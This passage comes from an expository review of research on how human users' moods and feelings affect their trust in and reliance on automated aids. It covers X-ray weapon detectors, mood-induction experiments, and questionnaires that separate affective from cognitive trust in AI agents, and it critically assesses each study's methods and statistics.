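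The correlation of −0.38 combines students who had different detectors, so part of it may also reflect a reasonable response to a better machine. Students liked the 85 percent detector more, and they had good reason to follow it more often. Drzakowski did not report the correlation separately for each detector.

Merritt separated the images by difficulty. Easy images held two to four items, with any weapon in plain view, while difficult ones held up to nine, with any weapon hidden or tilted. The link between liking and use grew stronger as the images became harder, and liking was most strongly linked to missed errors on the difficult images. This pattern fits the idea that feelings matter more when the evidence is ambiguous, because a student who can't tell whether an image contains a weapon has to decide whether to believe the detector. She made these comparisons after seeing the data, so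 they suggest a hypothesis for other experiments to test.

### The wish for an easier task

Drzakowski expected students who wanted to reduce their mental load to use the detector more and check it less. The correlations between this desire and use (0.11) and between this desire and catching errors (0.04) were not statistically significant. With 129 students, the true correlation with use could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 0.3, so a modest effect remains possible.

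Students agreed or disagreed with five statements, such as "I wish this task had been easier" and one about getting more frustrated than they would have liked. They answered after a minute of practice, before they had seen the detector. The statements did not measure workload, and Drzakowski thought they might measure how difficult students found the task. Students with low self-confidence gave higher answers (a correlation of −0.44).

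After the task, students also completed the NASA-TLX. Their average score, converted to her scale of 1 to 9, was about 4.9, which suggests a moderate workload. Scores did not differ reliably between students who had a choice and those who did not, and they were unrelated to how often students used the detector or how well they caught its errors.

The design of the task probably explains why. The image of the bag stayed on the screen during the five-second scan, and the student had nothing else to do. The student had to search the picture and make the final decision whether or not the detector was on, so the detector may have saved little effort. In the experiments where people missed a machine's failures, they were usually doing several tasks at once. Everyone in the thesis did the same single task, so the imposed workload did not vary, and her results cannot show how a heavy workload changes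 reliance.

The thesis also contains no evidence that workload affects reliance through users' feelings. Students' wish for an easier task was almost unrelated to how much they liked the detector, with correlations of 0.10 in the group that had a choice and −0.04 in the group that did not.

### Trust before and after working with a machine

In the thesis, people's general trust in machines correlated with their trust in the detector before the task (0.23) but not afterward (−0.02), as the theory of three layers of trust predicts. However, the questionnaire measuring general trust was poor. It asked about things such as bank machines and programming a video recorder, and answers to its questions were less consistent with one another than researchers usually require.

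In *Not all trust is created equal*, Merritt and Ilgen (2008) had 255 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated aid. The students answered the same six trust questions before and after using it. Merritt and Ilgen concluded that the answers before use reflected dispositional trust, which a person brings to any machine, and that the later answers reflected history-based trust, which comes from experience with that particular machine. The two kinds of trust related differently to other variables, so the conclusions of a study that measures trust only once may depend on when it does so.

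Their other main result is that students' perceptions of the aid explained 52 percent of the variation in trust beyond what its actual properties explained. Two students may use equally accurate detectors but trust them differently because one sees a competent machine and the other sees an erratic one.

Part of the 52 percent may come from the wording of the questions. In the thesis, one of the six trust items described the detector as "a competent performer", and one of the items on perceived competence described it as "very competent". If the paper used similar items, perceptions would predict trust partly because students were answering nearly the same question twice. The result also does not show that students' feelings caused their judgments of the machine, although a cheerful student could well interpret the same errors differently from an irritable one.

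The 2008 study may not be independent of the thesis. Both had students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an automated aid, and they had nearly the same number of students (253 and 255). Both also used a six-item trust questionnaire before the task. The thesis lists 30 trust questions for after the task but reports analyzing 36, probably because the six earlier questions were asked again. The 2008 paper, published three years after Merritt's master's degree, is the earliest on trust in automation among the selected publications in her curriculum vitae (Merritt, 2020). Most or all of the students were probably the same people, though this is not proven, so it would be unwise to count the two studies as separate confirmations of the same finding.

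### Attitudes that people may not be able to report

All these studies depend on people being able to say how they feel. Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013), in *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, tried to measure attitudes toward automation without asking about them. They used the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can. If someone sorts faster when automation shares a response key with pleasant words than with unpleasant words, psychologists infer a favorable implicit attitude, an automatic reaction the person may be unaware of.

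The participants also filled in a questionnaire on their propensity to trust machines and then screened X-ray images with an automated aid whose errors varied in number and obviousness. Their implicit attitudes did not correlate significantly with their stated propensity to trust. When it was unclear how well the aid was performing, people with more favorable implicit attitudes trusted it more, even after accounting for their stated propensity. When the errors were obvious, people who scored high on both measures trusted the aid more.

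The result for unclear performance resembles the thesis's link between liking and use on difficult images, because in both cases an existing attitude mattered when the evidence was ambiguous. But an implicit attitude toward automation in general is different from liking for a particular detector. The study measured trust as its outcome, so the finding does not show that implicit attitudes change what people do. The test of implicit attitudes is also unreliable for individuals, as the same person often gets a noticeably different score on another day.

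Merritt and colleagues concluded that users may be unable to say accurately why they trust a system. If they are right, a screener who is asked why they followed the detector may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with the real cause. The researchers also suggested that designers might use implicit attitudes to calibrate trust. Making people feel better about automation would not be enough, because a favorable attitude raises trust in good and bad systems alike. It would improve calibration for people who trust a good system too little and worsen it for people who already trust a poor one too much.

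### When a machine and a person give conflicting advice

In the thesis, a student who switched on the detector may have liked it or may simply have wanted help from any source. The 2015 experiment by Merritt and colleagues makes it easier to tell these motives apart, because a machine and a supposed human adviser gave participants conflicting advice. Someone who only wanted help could take it from either, so a preference for the machine should show in which advice they followed.

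Relative liking is how much more a participant liked the machine than the human adviser. Someone who rates the machine 4 and the person 3 has the same relative liking as someone who rates them 3 and 2, even though the second participant likes both less. Among participants who relied on advice, those with greater relative liking for the machine shifted their reliance toward it during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither relative liking nor relative trust was significantly related to whose advice they followed.

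The early effect of liking agrees with the mood experiment of Merritt (2011), in which liking predicted reliance early in the task and trust predicted it later. But in the experiment with two advisers, trust did not predict reliance later. Participants may by then have worked out how to handle disagreements, for instance by relying on what they saw themselves whenever the advisers differed. The result on liking also excludes the many participants who ignored both advisers throughout, so the lack of a relationship in the second half may partly reflect a small sample.

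## Experiments that change users' mood or emotion

A correlation between liking a machine and using it doesn't show which came first. An experimenter can avoid part of this problem by changing how people feel before they use the machine. Suppose people screen bags for knives with the help of an automated detector, and are randomly assigned to watch a cheerful or a sad film clip beforehand. The two groups should be about equally good at spotting knives and equally used to machines. The detector can't have caused the mood, because the clip comes before the first bag. If one group then trusts the detector more, by a margin too large for chance, the clip must be responsible.

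Psychologists call this mood induction. They show people film clips or images, or have them write about a happy or infuriating memory, and then ask how they feel to check that the method worked. They call feelings unrelated to the task incidental affect, and feelings caused by the task integral affect. Making a chatbot act warmly also changes users' feelings, but because it changes the system too, any effect on trust may come from what users infer about the system.

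Random assignment shows the clip's effect on use, but not how much of that effect comes through liking. Suppose the cheerful clip raises average liking by 0.4 points and use of the detector from 16 to 18 percent of bags. If the clip affects use only through liking, each point of liking adds 2 / 0.4 = 5 percentage points of use. Suppose also that, among people who saw the same clip, those who like the detector one point more use it on 15 percentage points more bags. Two thirds of that difference must then have another source, such as lucky early scans that raised both liking and use. The calculation fails if the clip also raises trust or makes people less inclined to study an unclear image, because the 2-point increase can then no longer be attributed to liking alone.

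### Merritt's film clips

Merritt used this method with the X-ray task in 2011. Participants watched video clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood. The clips probably came from *Austin Powers*, an episode of *Seinfeld*, *Bambi* and *War of the Worlds*, which are in her reference list. Participants then screened X-ray images with the help of a fictitious automated system. At five points, Merritt measured how much they trusted, liked and relied on the system, and how accurate they thought the system and they themselves were. She combined these measures with participants' current feelings and their propensity to trust machines in a structural equation model.

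Happiness raised both trust and liking throughout the task. Liking was the only significant predictor of reliance early in the task, and trust predicted reliance later. Neither the machine's perceived accuracy nor the participants' had a significant direct effect on reliance at any point.

The lasting effect of happiness is surprising, because a feeling unrelated to the system should matter less once people have seen the system succeed and fail. The affect infusion model can explain the effect if people interpret each ambiguous result in line with their mood. The effect could also last because a first impression formed in that mood persists after the mood has faded.

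People may still have taken the system's accuracy into account, because it could have affected reliance through trust. The result for participants' own accuracy is harder to explain. Like the thesis, it counts against the theory that people weigh their trust in a machine against their self-confidence.

Merritt controlled only which clips people saw, not how much they liked or trusted the system, so her evidence that liking leads to reliance is still correlational. It is better evidence than her thesis provided, though, because she measured both repeatedly. Happiness raised both trust and liking, so the mood induction cannot show whether happiness would affect reliance through one or the other. Even if happiness raises liking, and people who like the system more rely on it more, people who saw the cheerful clips did not necessarily rely on it more. Liking that comes from a film may not influence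 behavior the way liking that comes from a good experience does.

The shift from liking to trust as the predictor of reliance over the course of the task may be less clear than it looks. Liking and trust were closely related in the thesis, so small chance variations in the data can determine which of them appears to predict reliance. Testing four possible predictors at five points also gives up to 20 links to reliance, and one would be expected to reach significance by chance even if none were real. An exact repetition of the experiment would show whether liking still predicts reliance first and trust later.

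Merritt suggested that positive feelings are easy to induce and might be used to make people like a new system more, which she thought could be key to relying on it appropriately. As with implicit attitudes, this would help only people who trust a good system too little, because a cheerful clip raises liking whether or not the system is good.

*Accounting for the human in cyberspace* (Stokes, Lyons and colleagues, 2010) examined how mood affects trust in automation. Later researchers cite it as evidence that a person's emotional state can affect how readily they delegate tasks to autonomous agents.

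### Shirase's test of five emotions

Shirase (2026) tested the idea again in *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Missouri–St. Louis with Merritt as adviser. The task was again X-ray screening with a decision aid. Shirase tried to induce happiness, interest, anger, sadness or fear, rather than a general good or bad mood, and examined trust in the aid, reliance on it, and how well both held up after the aid made errors.

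The inductions produced some of the intended emotions, but emotion was not significantly related to trust or reliance. Participants' propensity to trust machines strongly predicted their initial trust in the aid. The thesis had a similar result for trust before the task.

The two experiments appear to conflict, even though they are similar and the same researcher was involved in both. She had reason to expect an effect the second time.

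One possible reason is sample size. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups with 80 percent probability takes about 174 people per group, or about 350 people for an experiment with two moods and 870 for one with five emotions. With 50 people per emotion, an experiment has at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is 0.56 standard deviations or more, which would be a large effect for a film clip.

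A significant result and a non-significant one can also come from the same true effect. Suppose one experiment estimates that happiness raises trust by 0.35 standard deviations and another estimates 0.15, each with a standard error of 0.15. The first result is significant (0.35 / 0.15 = 2.3) and the second is not (0.15 / 0.15 = 1). But the difference between them is 0.20, with a standard error of 0.21, so the two estimates are consistent with each other. To show that mood has no meaningful effect, a researcher would need a narrow range of plausible values close to zero, and a non-significant result doesn't establish that.

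A weak or brief mood may also explain the result. Shirase did induce certain emotions, so a complete failure of the method cannot be the explanation, but people may have calmed down before the first difficult bag. A rating taken right after the induction would not show this, and one taken at the end of the task would mix the induced emotion with people's feelings about their performance.

The choice of emotions could explain why the difference was larger in Merritt's work, because happiness and sadness contrast more than sadness and anger, or happiness and interest. It cannot explain everything, because both experiments included happiness. Experiments on trust between people suggest that distinctions between emotions matter. *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (2023) describes work by Jennifer Dunn and Maurice Schweitzer, who found that happy people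 trusted an unfamiliar person more than sad people did, and sad people more than angry ones. Emotion made no significant difference when people knew the person.

The affect infusion model predicts that last finding, which also suggests another reason the two experiments conflict. They were fifteen years apart, and people in 2026 have probably used far more automated advisers than students had in 2011. A participant with a settled opinion of such systems can recall it instead of forming a new one. The strong influence of propensity to trust in Shirase's data fits this explanation, but it would fit equally well if mood had never mattered much.

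The aid's accuracy could also matter, since Merritt's other studies suggest that feelings matter more when an aid's performance is unclear. To test this, an experiment would have to vary both mood and accuracy. We can't tell from these two X-ray experiments whether their results are due to the aid's accuracy or to having too few participants.

*The Effects of Emotions on Trust in Human-Computer Interaction* (2023) surveys 29 experiments and other empirical studies. In many of them, positive emotions, or systems whose emotional tone matched the user's, led to higher trust. Other studies found effects only for some users or situations, no effect, or a loss of trust because people found an emotional system sarcastic or uncanny. The count of positive results probably overstates how dependable the effect is, since researchers publish significant findings more readily than null ones. The count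 also combines studies of the user's own mood with studies of the system's emotional behavior.

### Induced mood and the machine's performance

In *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, a driving experiment that varied both emotion and reliability, researchers at Virginia Tech put 48 students in a simulator of a car that drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. Each student first spent 12 minutes writing about a happy experience, an infuriating one or, in the neutral group, the previous day's schedule. A small humanoid robot beside the driver then announced events such as a blocked road, a mechanical fault or fog. The robot was always correct in one drive, while a different robot in the other drive got one in three pieces of information wrong. The drivers could refuse some of the requests to take over.

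The drivers rated their cognitive and affective trust after each drive. Emotion and reliability interacted in their effect on affective trust, which was higher among happy drivers with the reliable robot than among the other drivers with the unreliable one. Happy drivers with the reliable robot also took over more smoothly. Emotion did not significantly affect cognitive trust or the other measures of driving performance.

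The evidence is too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that affective trust requires both a happy driver and a reliable system. Comparing happy drivers who had the good robot with angry or neutral drivers who had the bad one can't separate the effect of emotion from the effect of the robot. Each emotion group also had only 16 drivers, so the experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if that difference was about one standard deviation. It would usually have missed an effect on cognitive trust of the size that a writing task could plausibly produce.

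Research on trust between people may explain the combination of happiness and reliability. Ohio State University's *Study* (2010) reports five experiments by the management researcher Robert Lount, in which people in a good mood were more likely than people in a neutral mood to follow cues or stereotypes when deciding whether to trust someone. A good mood could therefore raise or lower trust, depending on the cues. If the same holds for machines, happiness should raise trust in a detector with a good reputation and lower trust in one that looks shoddy. An experimenter who gave every participant the same mediocre aid might then find no average effect of happiness, because some people would notice encouraging cues and others discouraging ones.

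Results with a smart speaker fit neither this account nor the older theories of mood. Stanford University's *Stanford researchers study trust in autonomous products* describes an experiment in which researchers put participants in a good or bad mood before having them ask a speaker questions. According to Electronics360's *Study* (2020), there were 63 participants, and the speaker was switched off while a device underneath it played recorded answers. Both moods raised trust among people who thought the speaker had met their expectations, but mood, age, gender and education made no difference among those who were disappointed.

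Both the affect infusion model and the feelings-as-information theory predict that a bad mood lowers trust, so an increase in trust does not fit either one. The researchers did not investigate the cause, but pointed to theory that emotional people may be more tolerant of a product. A second experiment gave the same result, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

This comparison may be biased, though, because people judged whether the speaker met their expectations after the mood induction, so the induction may have affected who ended up in the satisfied group. If a bad mood makes people harder to please, the gloomy people who were still satisfied would be unusually well disposed toward the speaker, which would explain their high trust better than their mood would. Comparing everyone in each mood group, satisfied or not, avoids this problem. The satisfied group was also small. If 42 of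 the 63 people were satisfied and evenly divided among good, bad and neutral moods, each mood had 14 people.

The speaker's performance mattered more to trust than anything about the user, and a machine's performance also changes how people feel. Avetisian, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles*, randomly assigned 105 people on an online platform to watch either a self-driving car crash into an overturned truck or a series of self-driving cars avoiding danger. Before the videos, the two groups gave similar ratings on 19 emotions. Afterward they differed on every one. These are some of the average ratings, where higher numbers mean a stronger emotion:

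| Emotion | After the crash | After the successes |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid | 5.57 | 3.64 |
| Nervous | 5.69 | 4.42 |
| Confused | 4.92 | 3.47 |
| Hostile | 4.90 | 3.53 |
| Secure | 3.80 | 4.91 |
| Happy | 4.08 | 4.84 |

Fear differed by about 1.2 standard deviations and happiness by about 0.4. People who saw the successes also trusted the cars more. Avetisian and colleagues describe the emotions as a result of high or low trust, but the videos changed both, so the experiment cannot show whether trust changed the emotions, the emotions changed trust, or the videos changed each separately.

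A single video of a failure therefore produced a large emotional difference. Someone who watches a comedy clip and then sees the detector clear a bag with a gun in it will soon have feelings caused by the detector itself, which could explain why incidental moods have weak effects on trust in systems that people watch succeed and fail. Driving may also differ from baggage screening in this respect. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) argues that when time is short and the risk is high, emotions can act as quick signals that lead people to rely on automation or avoid it.

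In *Affective Process in Multi-User Interaction and Trust in Shared Technology*, Xu (2016) measured both kinds of feeling in one experiment. Pairs of people, one operating a system and the other depending on it, first looked at pleasant, neutral or unpleasant images. They then worked on several tasks at once while Xu varied the tasks' difficulty and the technology's reliability. Software estimated their feelings from video of their faces as they worked, and they rated their trust in the technology afterward.

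The images had no significant overall effect on trust, but feelings during the task mediated the effects of both the images and the working conditions on trust. Both results can hold because a small indirect effect is easier to detect by testing each step than by testing the overall effect. For example, if the images shift people's feelings during the task by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of feeling shifts trust by 0.3, the images shift trust by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting that effect directly would take about 3,900 people split between two groups.

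The second step is again a correlation. When a system works, people smile and have good reason to trust it, so facial expressions could predict trust without influencing it. Xu varied reliability and could account for the differences it caused between conditions, but equally reliable technology may still have worked better for some pairs than others by chance. In an earlier experiment in the same dissertation, partners also influenced each other's expressions from moment to moment, so some of a control room operator's feelings about a machine may come from a nearby colleague.

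### Anger, anxiety and explained advice from AI

Earlier experiments used weapon detectors, but more recent ones use AI systems that explain their recommendations. *Human Factors in XAI* (Lammert, 2025), a dissertation at Paderborn University, collects several experiments by Lammert and colleagues, most of them on gambling decisions. In the gambling experiments, a person chooses from a list of gambles that vary in risk, receives a recommendation from an AI system, and may then change the choice. The main measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves toward the recommendation, as a fraction of the distance between it and the first choice. Someone who first chooses position 4, is advised to choose 8 and settles on 6 has a weight of advice of (6 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.5.

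Unlike whether a bag contains a knife, the best gamble depends partly on how much risk a person wants to take. It is therefore harder to judge whether moving toward the advice was a good decision, and the results are little help in assessing overreliance.

In two laboratory experiments, Lammert and colleagues had people spend five minutes recalling a happy or an anxious experience, which produced the intended emotion. In the second experiment, anxious people's heart rates rose more than happy people's, although software that read emotions from their faces did not detect the difference. The emotions appeared to bias which gambles people chose. But only six people changed their choice after the system explained its recommendation, far too few to show whether anxiety or happiness affects reliance.

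Another experiment measured arousal, meaning how activated or agitated people felt, without inducing it, and split participants at the median into a calmer and a more aroused half. The more aroused half followed the system's advice more when it came with either of two kinds of explanation than when it came with none. One kind listed the three factors that contributed most to the recommendation. The other listed no factors but pointed out that emotions might have influenced the person's first choice. The calmer half relied more on advice with no explanation than on advice with the three-factor list. Whether people's feelings were pleasant or unpleasant had no consistent effect.

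If arousal matters and pleasantness does not, experiments that compare cheerful and sad moods may be varying the wrong thing. Anger and excitement are both highly arousing, while sadness usually is not. However, people who feel agitated at the start of an online experiment may also differ from calm people in how much they like gambling, how closely they pay attention or how quickly they want to finish. An experimenter would have to induce arousal to rule this out.

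Lammert then ran an online experiment on anger. Half of the participants first read an instruction to stay neutral and approach the experiment objectively and analytically. Everyone then went through a procedure designed to make them angry, made a choice, and received a recommendation with a three-factor explanation, an emotional explanation or no explanation. Angry people relied more on the advice when it came with either explanation. The instruction to stay neutral was also associated with more reliance, and reliance appeared highest when people received both the instruction and an explanation.

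Every participant went through the anger induction, so the experiment shows how explanations and instructions affect people who have just been made angry, but not whether anger itself raises or lowers reliance. The instruction may have worked by reducing anger, which would make it evidence about emotion, or by suggesting that accepting the computer's recommendation was the analytical thing to do. If it worked by reducing anger, people who read it should have become less angry than the others, and those whose anger dropped most should have moved furthest toward the advice.

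Even if anger clearly affected trust, that alone would not show how angry people behave. In an experiment that did not induce any emotion, Lammert and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow the system's advice with the three-factor explanation than without one. But among people who followed the advice, those given the explanation reported less trust than those given none. An experimenter who induces a mood and measures only trust could therefore predict the wrong change in behavior.

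## Questionnaires that separate affective from cognitive trust

Most of the studies so far depend on people's ratings of their own trust and liking. If those ratings cannot distinguish a feeling about a machine from a judgment of its competence, then finding that one predicts use better than the other means little. This is a serious concern, because liking and trust had a correlation of 0.74 in Merritt's thesis.

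### How researchers build and test a scale

Researchers begin by collecting items, which are statements or words that seem to express the attitude they want to measure. They remove the repetitive or unclear ones and have a few hundred people rate the rest. Then they run a factor analysis, which groups items by how closely their ratings correlate. If people who call a detector reliable also tend to call it competent, and people who call it caring also tend to call it kind, but ratings of competence are only loosely related to ratings of kindness, the analysis will produce two factors. Each item has a loading on each factor, which is roughly how strongly its ratings depend on that factor. Researchers usually drop items that load heavily on both.

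Researchers name each factor by reading the items in its group, so the label "affective trust" is an interpretation of the items' wording.

Researchers also check reliability, the degree to which the items in a scale agree, usually with Cronbach's alpha. For k items with equal variances and an average correlation of r, alpha is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, recommend an alpha above 0.7 for an experimental scale and above 0.8 for an established one, but below 0.95 for either, because a higher value suggests that the items repeat one another. Alpha rises with the number of items. The 36 trust items in Merritt's thesis had an alpha of 0.96, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.40. Nine items would need an average correlation of 0.73 to reach the same alpha.

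A high alpha does not show that two scales measure different things. Researchers can test this by collecting ratings from new people and checking whether a two-factor model fits the ratings better than a one-factor model. They can also vary something that should affect only one kind of trust, such as how warmly a chatbot writes, and see whether only that rating changes.

### Liking, faith and attachment

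Some of the liking and trust items in Drzakowski's thesis are nearly interchangeable. AWD stands for the weapon detector:

| Liking | Trust |
|---|---|
| "Overall, I feel positively toward the AWD" | "Overall, I think the AWD is trustworthy" |
| "I was glad I had the option of using the AWD" | "I can count on the AWD to be there" |
| "The AWD made me feel uncomfortable" | "I feel comfortable letting it screen the bags" |

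The trust item about comfort measures what Drzakowski called faith. She adapted it from a questionnaire for couples, which defined faith as "feelings of confidence in the relationship" and in the partner's caring, according to PsyToolkit, a collection of psychological tests. Eight of the 24 items she adapted from that questionnaire measured faith. Her trust scale therefore included feelings from the start, and some of its correlation with liking comes from the items' wording.

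However, liking correlated only slightly more strongly with pre-task faith than with pre-task trust. Among students who could choose whether to use the detector, the correlations were 0.44 for faith and 0.39 for trust. Among the other students, they were 0.26 and 0.23. If faith were mostly a feeling, the differences should have been larger.

Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire on trust in computers has 25 items, five for each of the five components of their theory. The two affective components are faith and personal attachment. People with a high faith score say they believe the system's advice without knowing for certain that it is correct, and believe the system rather than themselves when they are unsure. People with a high attachment score say they like using the system to make decisions, that it suits their way of deciding, and that they would feel a sense of loss if they could no longer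 use it. The item about loss closely resembles the one McAllister used for colleagues.

The faith items come close to describing reliance. Someone who agrees that they believe a system over themselves has almost said they would follow its advice, so a correlation between faith and following advice would reveal little about feelings. The attachment items are ambiguous because Madsen and Gregor count liking as part of trust and Merritt does not. Researchers could therefore conclude from the same answers either that affective trust predicts use or that liking predicts it and trust does not.

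### A scale for AI agents

Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, tried to build a scale that measures affective and cognitive trust in AI agents separately. They collected 56 adjectives from five earlier models of trust, including those of McAllister and of Madsen and Gregor. They reduced these to 33 pairs of opposites, such as "incompetent – competent" and "apathetic – empathetic", and expected 20 pairs to measure cognitive trust and 13 affective trust.

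Shang and colleagues paid 200 Americans on the online platform Amazon Mechanical Turk to read two short scenarios each and kept the answers of 151. The scenarios described a human or AI assistant in health diagnosis, self-driving taxis, personal training or tutoring. The researchers made some assistants seem trustworthy and others untrustworthy by varying either their ability or their warmth. After each scenario, participants rated the assistant on the 33 pairs and said how much they trusted it overall.

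The factor analysis produced two factors. Shang and colleagues dropped six pairs that did not belong clearly to either one, which left 18 cognitive pairs with an alpha of 0.98 and nine affective pairs with an alpha of 0.96. Both alphas are above Razin and Feigh's upper limit, and the average correlation between pairs within each scale is about 0.73, so the scales could probably be much shorter.

One of the discarded pairs was "unpleasant – likable", the closest of the 33 pairs to what Merritt measured as liking. If likability depends on both factors, liking is a poor measure of affective trust, and we would expect it to correlate with trust, as it did in Merritt's studies.

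The remaining affective pairs describe how caring, sensitive, patient or cordial the assistant is, not what the user feels. A person can judge that a chatbot writes with empathy and still find it creepy. Only one of the nine pairs, "impersonal – personal", draws on Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire, so two scales meant to measure affective trust have little in common.

The evidence that the two factors are separate is also mixed. They correlated at 0.78, sharing about 61 percent of their variance, even though the scenarios had varied warmth and ability separately. Shang and colleagues then tested the structure on a new sample of 44 people, who each rated two chatbots, and reported that two factors fitted well. However, the paper reports 494 degrees of freedom for this model, while the final scale of 27 pairs would give 323. Degrees of freedom are the number of variances and covariances in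 the data minus the number of quantities the model estimates, so 494 is the correct figure for the original 33 pairs (561 − 67).

The same figures raise doubts about the comparison with a simpler model. Shang and colleagues say their baseline had one factor, but its 528 degrees of freedom match a model in which ratings of the 33 pairs are all uncorrelated; a one-factor model would have 495. The result therefore shows only that people's ratings are correlated, not whether two factors fit better than one.

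The 44 participants also read two conversations, generated by ChatGPT, between a chatbot and a lonely user. The conversations differed only in whether the chatbot replied warmly. Participants rated the warm chatbot 0.95 points higher on the seven-point affective scale and 0.80 points higher on the cognitive scale. They may have thought that a warm reply was also a more competent one, which is reasonable when the task is to comfort someone. The two kinds of trust may not be separable in that setting.

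The last experiment used 168 people and varied warmth and competence independently. Each person read one conversation about a Wi-Fi problem and one about a conflict with another person. Shang and colleagues added an established scale of moral trust, which covers ethics and sincerity, and repeated the factor analysis with all the items. Most of the affective pairs still grouped together. The cognitive pairs split. Competence and reliability formed one group, while predictability, consistency and rationality joined another that included moral words such as "ethical" and "candid".

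In all three samples, both scales predicted how much people said they trusted the assistant overall. These are the differences in overall trust, in points, that went with a one-point difference on each scale:

| Sample | Cognitive scale | Affective scale |
|---|---|---|
| 151 people, written scenarios | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 44 people, replies to a lonely user | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 168 people, Wi-Fi and conflict advice | 0.87 | 0.38 |

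Cognitive trust was a stronger predictor than affective trust in all three samples, though only slightly stronger when the user wanted comfort. The affective scale still improved the model's predictions, which is the best evidence that it measures more than vague approval of the assistant. The moral scale did not improve them once the model included the other two scales.

Warmth and competence also interacted in the last experiment. Compared with an assistant that was neither warm nor competent, competence alone raised overall trust by 2.73 points on a seven-point scale, warmth alone raised it by 1.68, and both together raised it by 2.68 (2.73 + 1.68 − 1.73). Warmth therefore raised trust in an incompetent assistant but not in a competent one, though trust in the competent assistants may already have been too near the top of the scale to rise much. The study of trust between colleagues found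 a similar pattern in decisions about relying on a coworker.

Shang and colleagues recommend using warmth to build trust only in reliable systems. Designers might do the opposite, because the study's result suggests that warmth increases trust most in the least reliable systems. It is unknown whether that trust would lead to overreliance, because participants only read conversations and never had to decide whether to follow advice.

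### What studies of AI count as affective trust

Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed how researchers measure trust in AI. They searched three databases for journal articles published before December 2023, found 1,283 results, and kept 45 studies that measured trust with more than one question. They excluded conference papers, where much research on AI appears.

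All but two of the studies measured some form of cognitive trust. According to the review's text, 24 measured affective trust, but its tables list 23. Of those 23, 18 asked about the system's honesty, benevolence or integrity. Such questions measure beliefs about the system's character, which a person could hold without any feeling toward it. Legood and colleagues made the same objection to McAllister's questionnaire.

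Researchers disagree about whether beliefs about benevolence and integrity belong to affective or cognitive trust. Shang and colleagues note that one team treated them as affective and another as cognitive. In Shang and colleagues' data, the item "dishonest – honest" loaded at 0.69 on the cognitive factor and 0.18 on the affective one. By that result, a study that Aquilino and colleagues count as measuring affective trust through honesty would have measured cognitive trust.

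Later work has not settled on Shang and colleagues' division. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) mention cognitive and affective trust, but one of their six principles instead divides trust in AI into performance (whether the system works) and morality (whether its apparent intentions are good). A belief that a chatbot is caring or altruistic fits under morality, but the user's own comfort or attachment has no clear place. They also point out that many questionnaires mix questions about trust with questions about whether a system is reliable, and think that separating the two may not be desirable. That view is sensible for measuring how much people trust a system, but less helpful for finding out whether a feeling adds anything to a belief.

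Aquilino and colleagues propose choosing the trust measure to suit the system. They expect affective trust to matter for chatbots and social robots, which resemble people, and cognitive trust to matter for tools. Five of the nine studies of decision-making assistants measured only cognitive trust. Following this advice could hide an effect, because researchers who assume that people have no feelings about a decision aid won't measure them. Liking predicted use of Merritt's weapon detector better than trust did, even though the detector didn't resemble a person.

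Only 13 of the 45 studies in the review collected these ratings from people who had just done a task with an AI system. In the others, participants recalled past experiences, read scenarios or answered questions about AI in general.

### Wanting less work and not wanting to check

Attitudes about workload separate much more clearly than the two kinds of trust do. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) wanted to measure people's general tendency toward complacency, or monitoring an automated system less than they should. A questionnaire from 1993 included items on video recorders and library card catalogs, and its four subscales had been unreliable in Merritt's thesis. In the new study, neither the 1993 questionnaire's original four factors nor a single factor fitted the answers well.

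Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new items, most of them about being busy, because people mainly neglect automation when other tasks compete for their attention. They collected answers from 500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 475. These are the items in shortened form, with their loadings. An R marks items that the researchers scored in reverse:

| Factor | Item | Loading |
|---|---|---|
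| Alleviating workload | Handing a task to automation makes sense when I am busy | 0.77 |
| Alleviating workload | In a busy life, I would let a system do some tasks | 0.78 |
| Alleviating workload | Automation should ease people's workload | 0.68 |
| Alleviating workload | If automation can help, I should attend more to other tasks | 0.72 |
| Alleviating workload | Distractions matter less when a system covers some work | 0.63 |
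| Monitoring | I should pay attention to how well an aid performs (R) | 0.49 |
| Monitoring | Constant monitoring is a waste of time | 0.54 |
| Monitoring | I am likely to watch for errors even when busy (R) | 0.63 |
| Monitoring | Running automation usually needs little attention | 0.67 |
| Monitoring | Careful watching takes time from better things | 0.59 |

A high score on the monitoring factor means reluctance to monitor. Merritt and colleagues found the two factors in a random half of the sample and tested them on the other half. They also compared the two-factor model with a one-factor model, a comparison missing from Shang and colleagues' figures. The misfit statistic, for which lower is better, was 84 with two factors and 318 with one. The factors correlated at only 0.21, so wanting automation to lighten one's work is only weakly related to being unwilling to check it.

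General trust in machines correlated at 0.56 with the factor for wanting a lighter workload and at 0.16 with the factor for reluctance to monitor.

The researchers asked participants to imagine being very busy in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car, and to say how often they would monitor the system. Reluctance to monitor, as measured by the scale, had a correlation of −0.38 with this intended monitoring. Wanting a lighter workload had a correlation of −0.07, which was not statistically significant. One passage in the paper reverses the result by describing people with high scores for reluctance to monitor as less complacent. Higher numbers on the outcome it calls complacency actually mean more checking.

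Some of the correlation of −0.38 comes from similar wording, because people who had just denied that they would watch automation carefully then said that they would not monitor it often. The participants were mostly familiar with everyday systems such as car navigation, and nobody observed what they did. Merritt and colleagues recommend testing the scale by tracking people's eye movements while they work. They also suggest that wanting a lighter workload may predict whether people switch a system on, though the thesis found no reliable link between wanting an easier task and using the detector.

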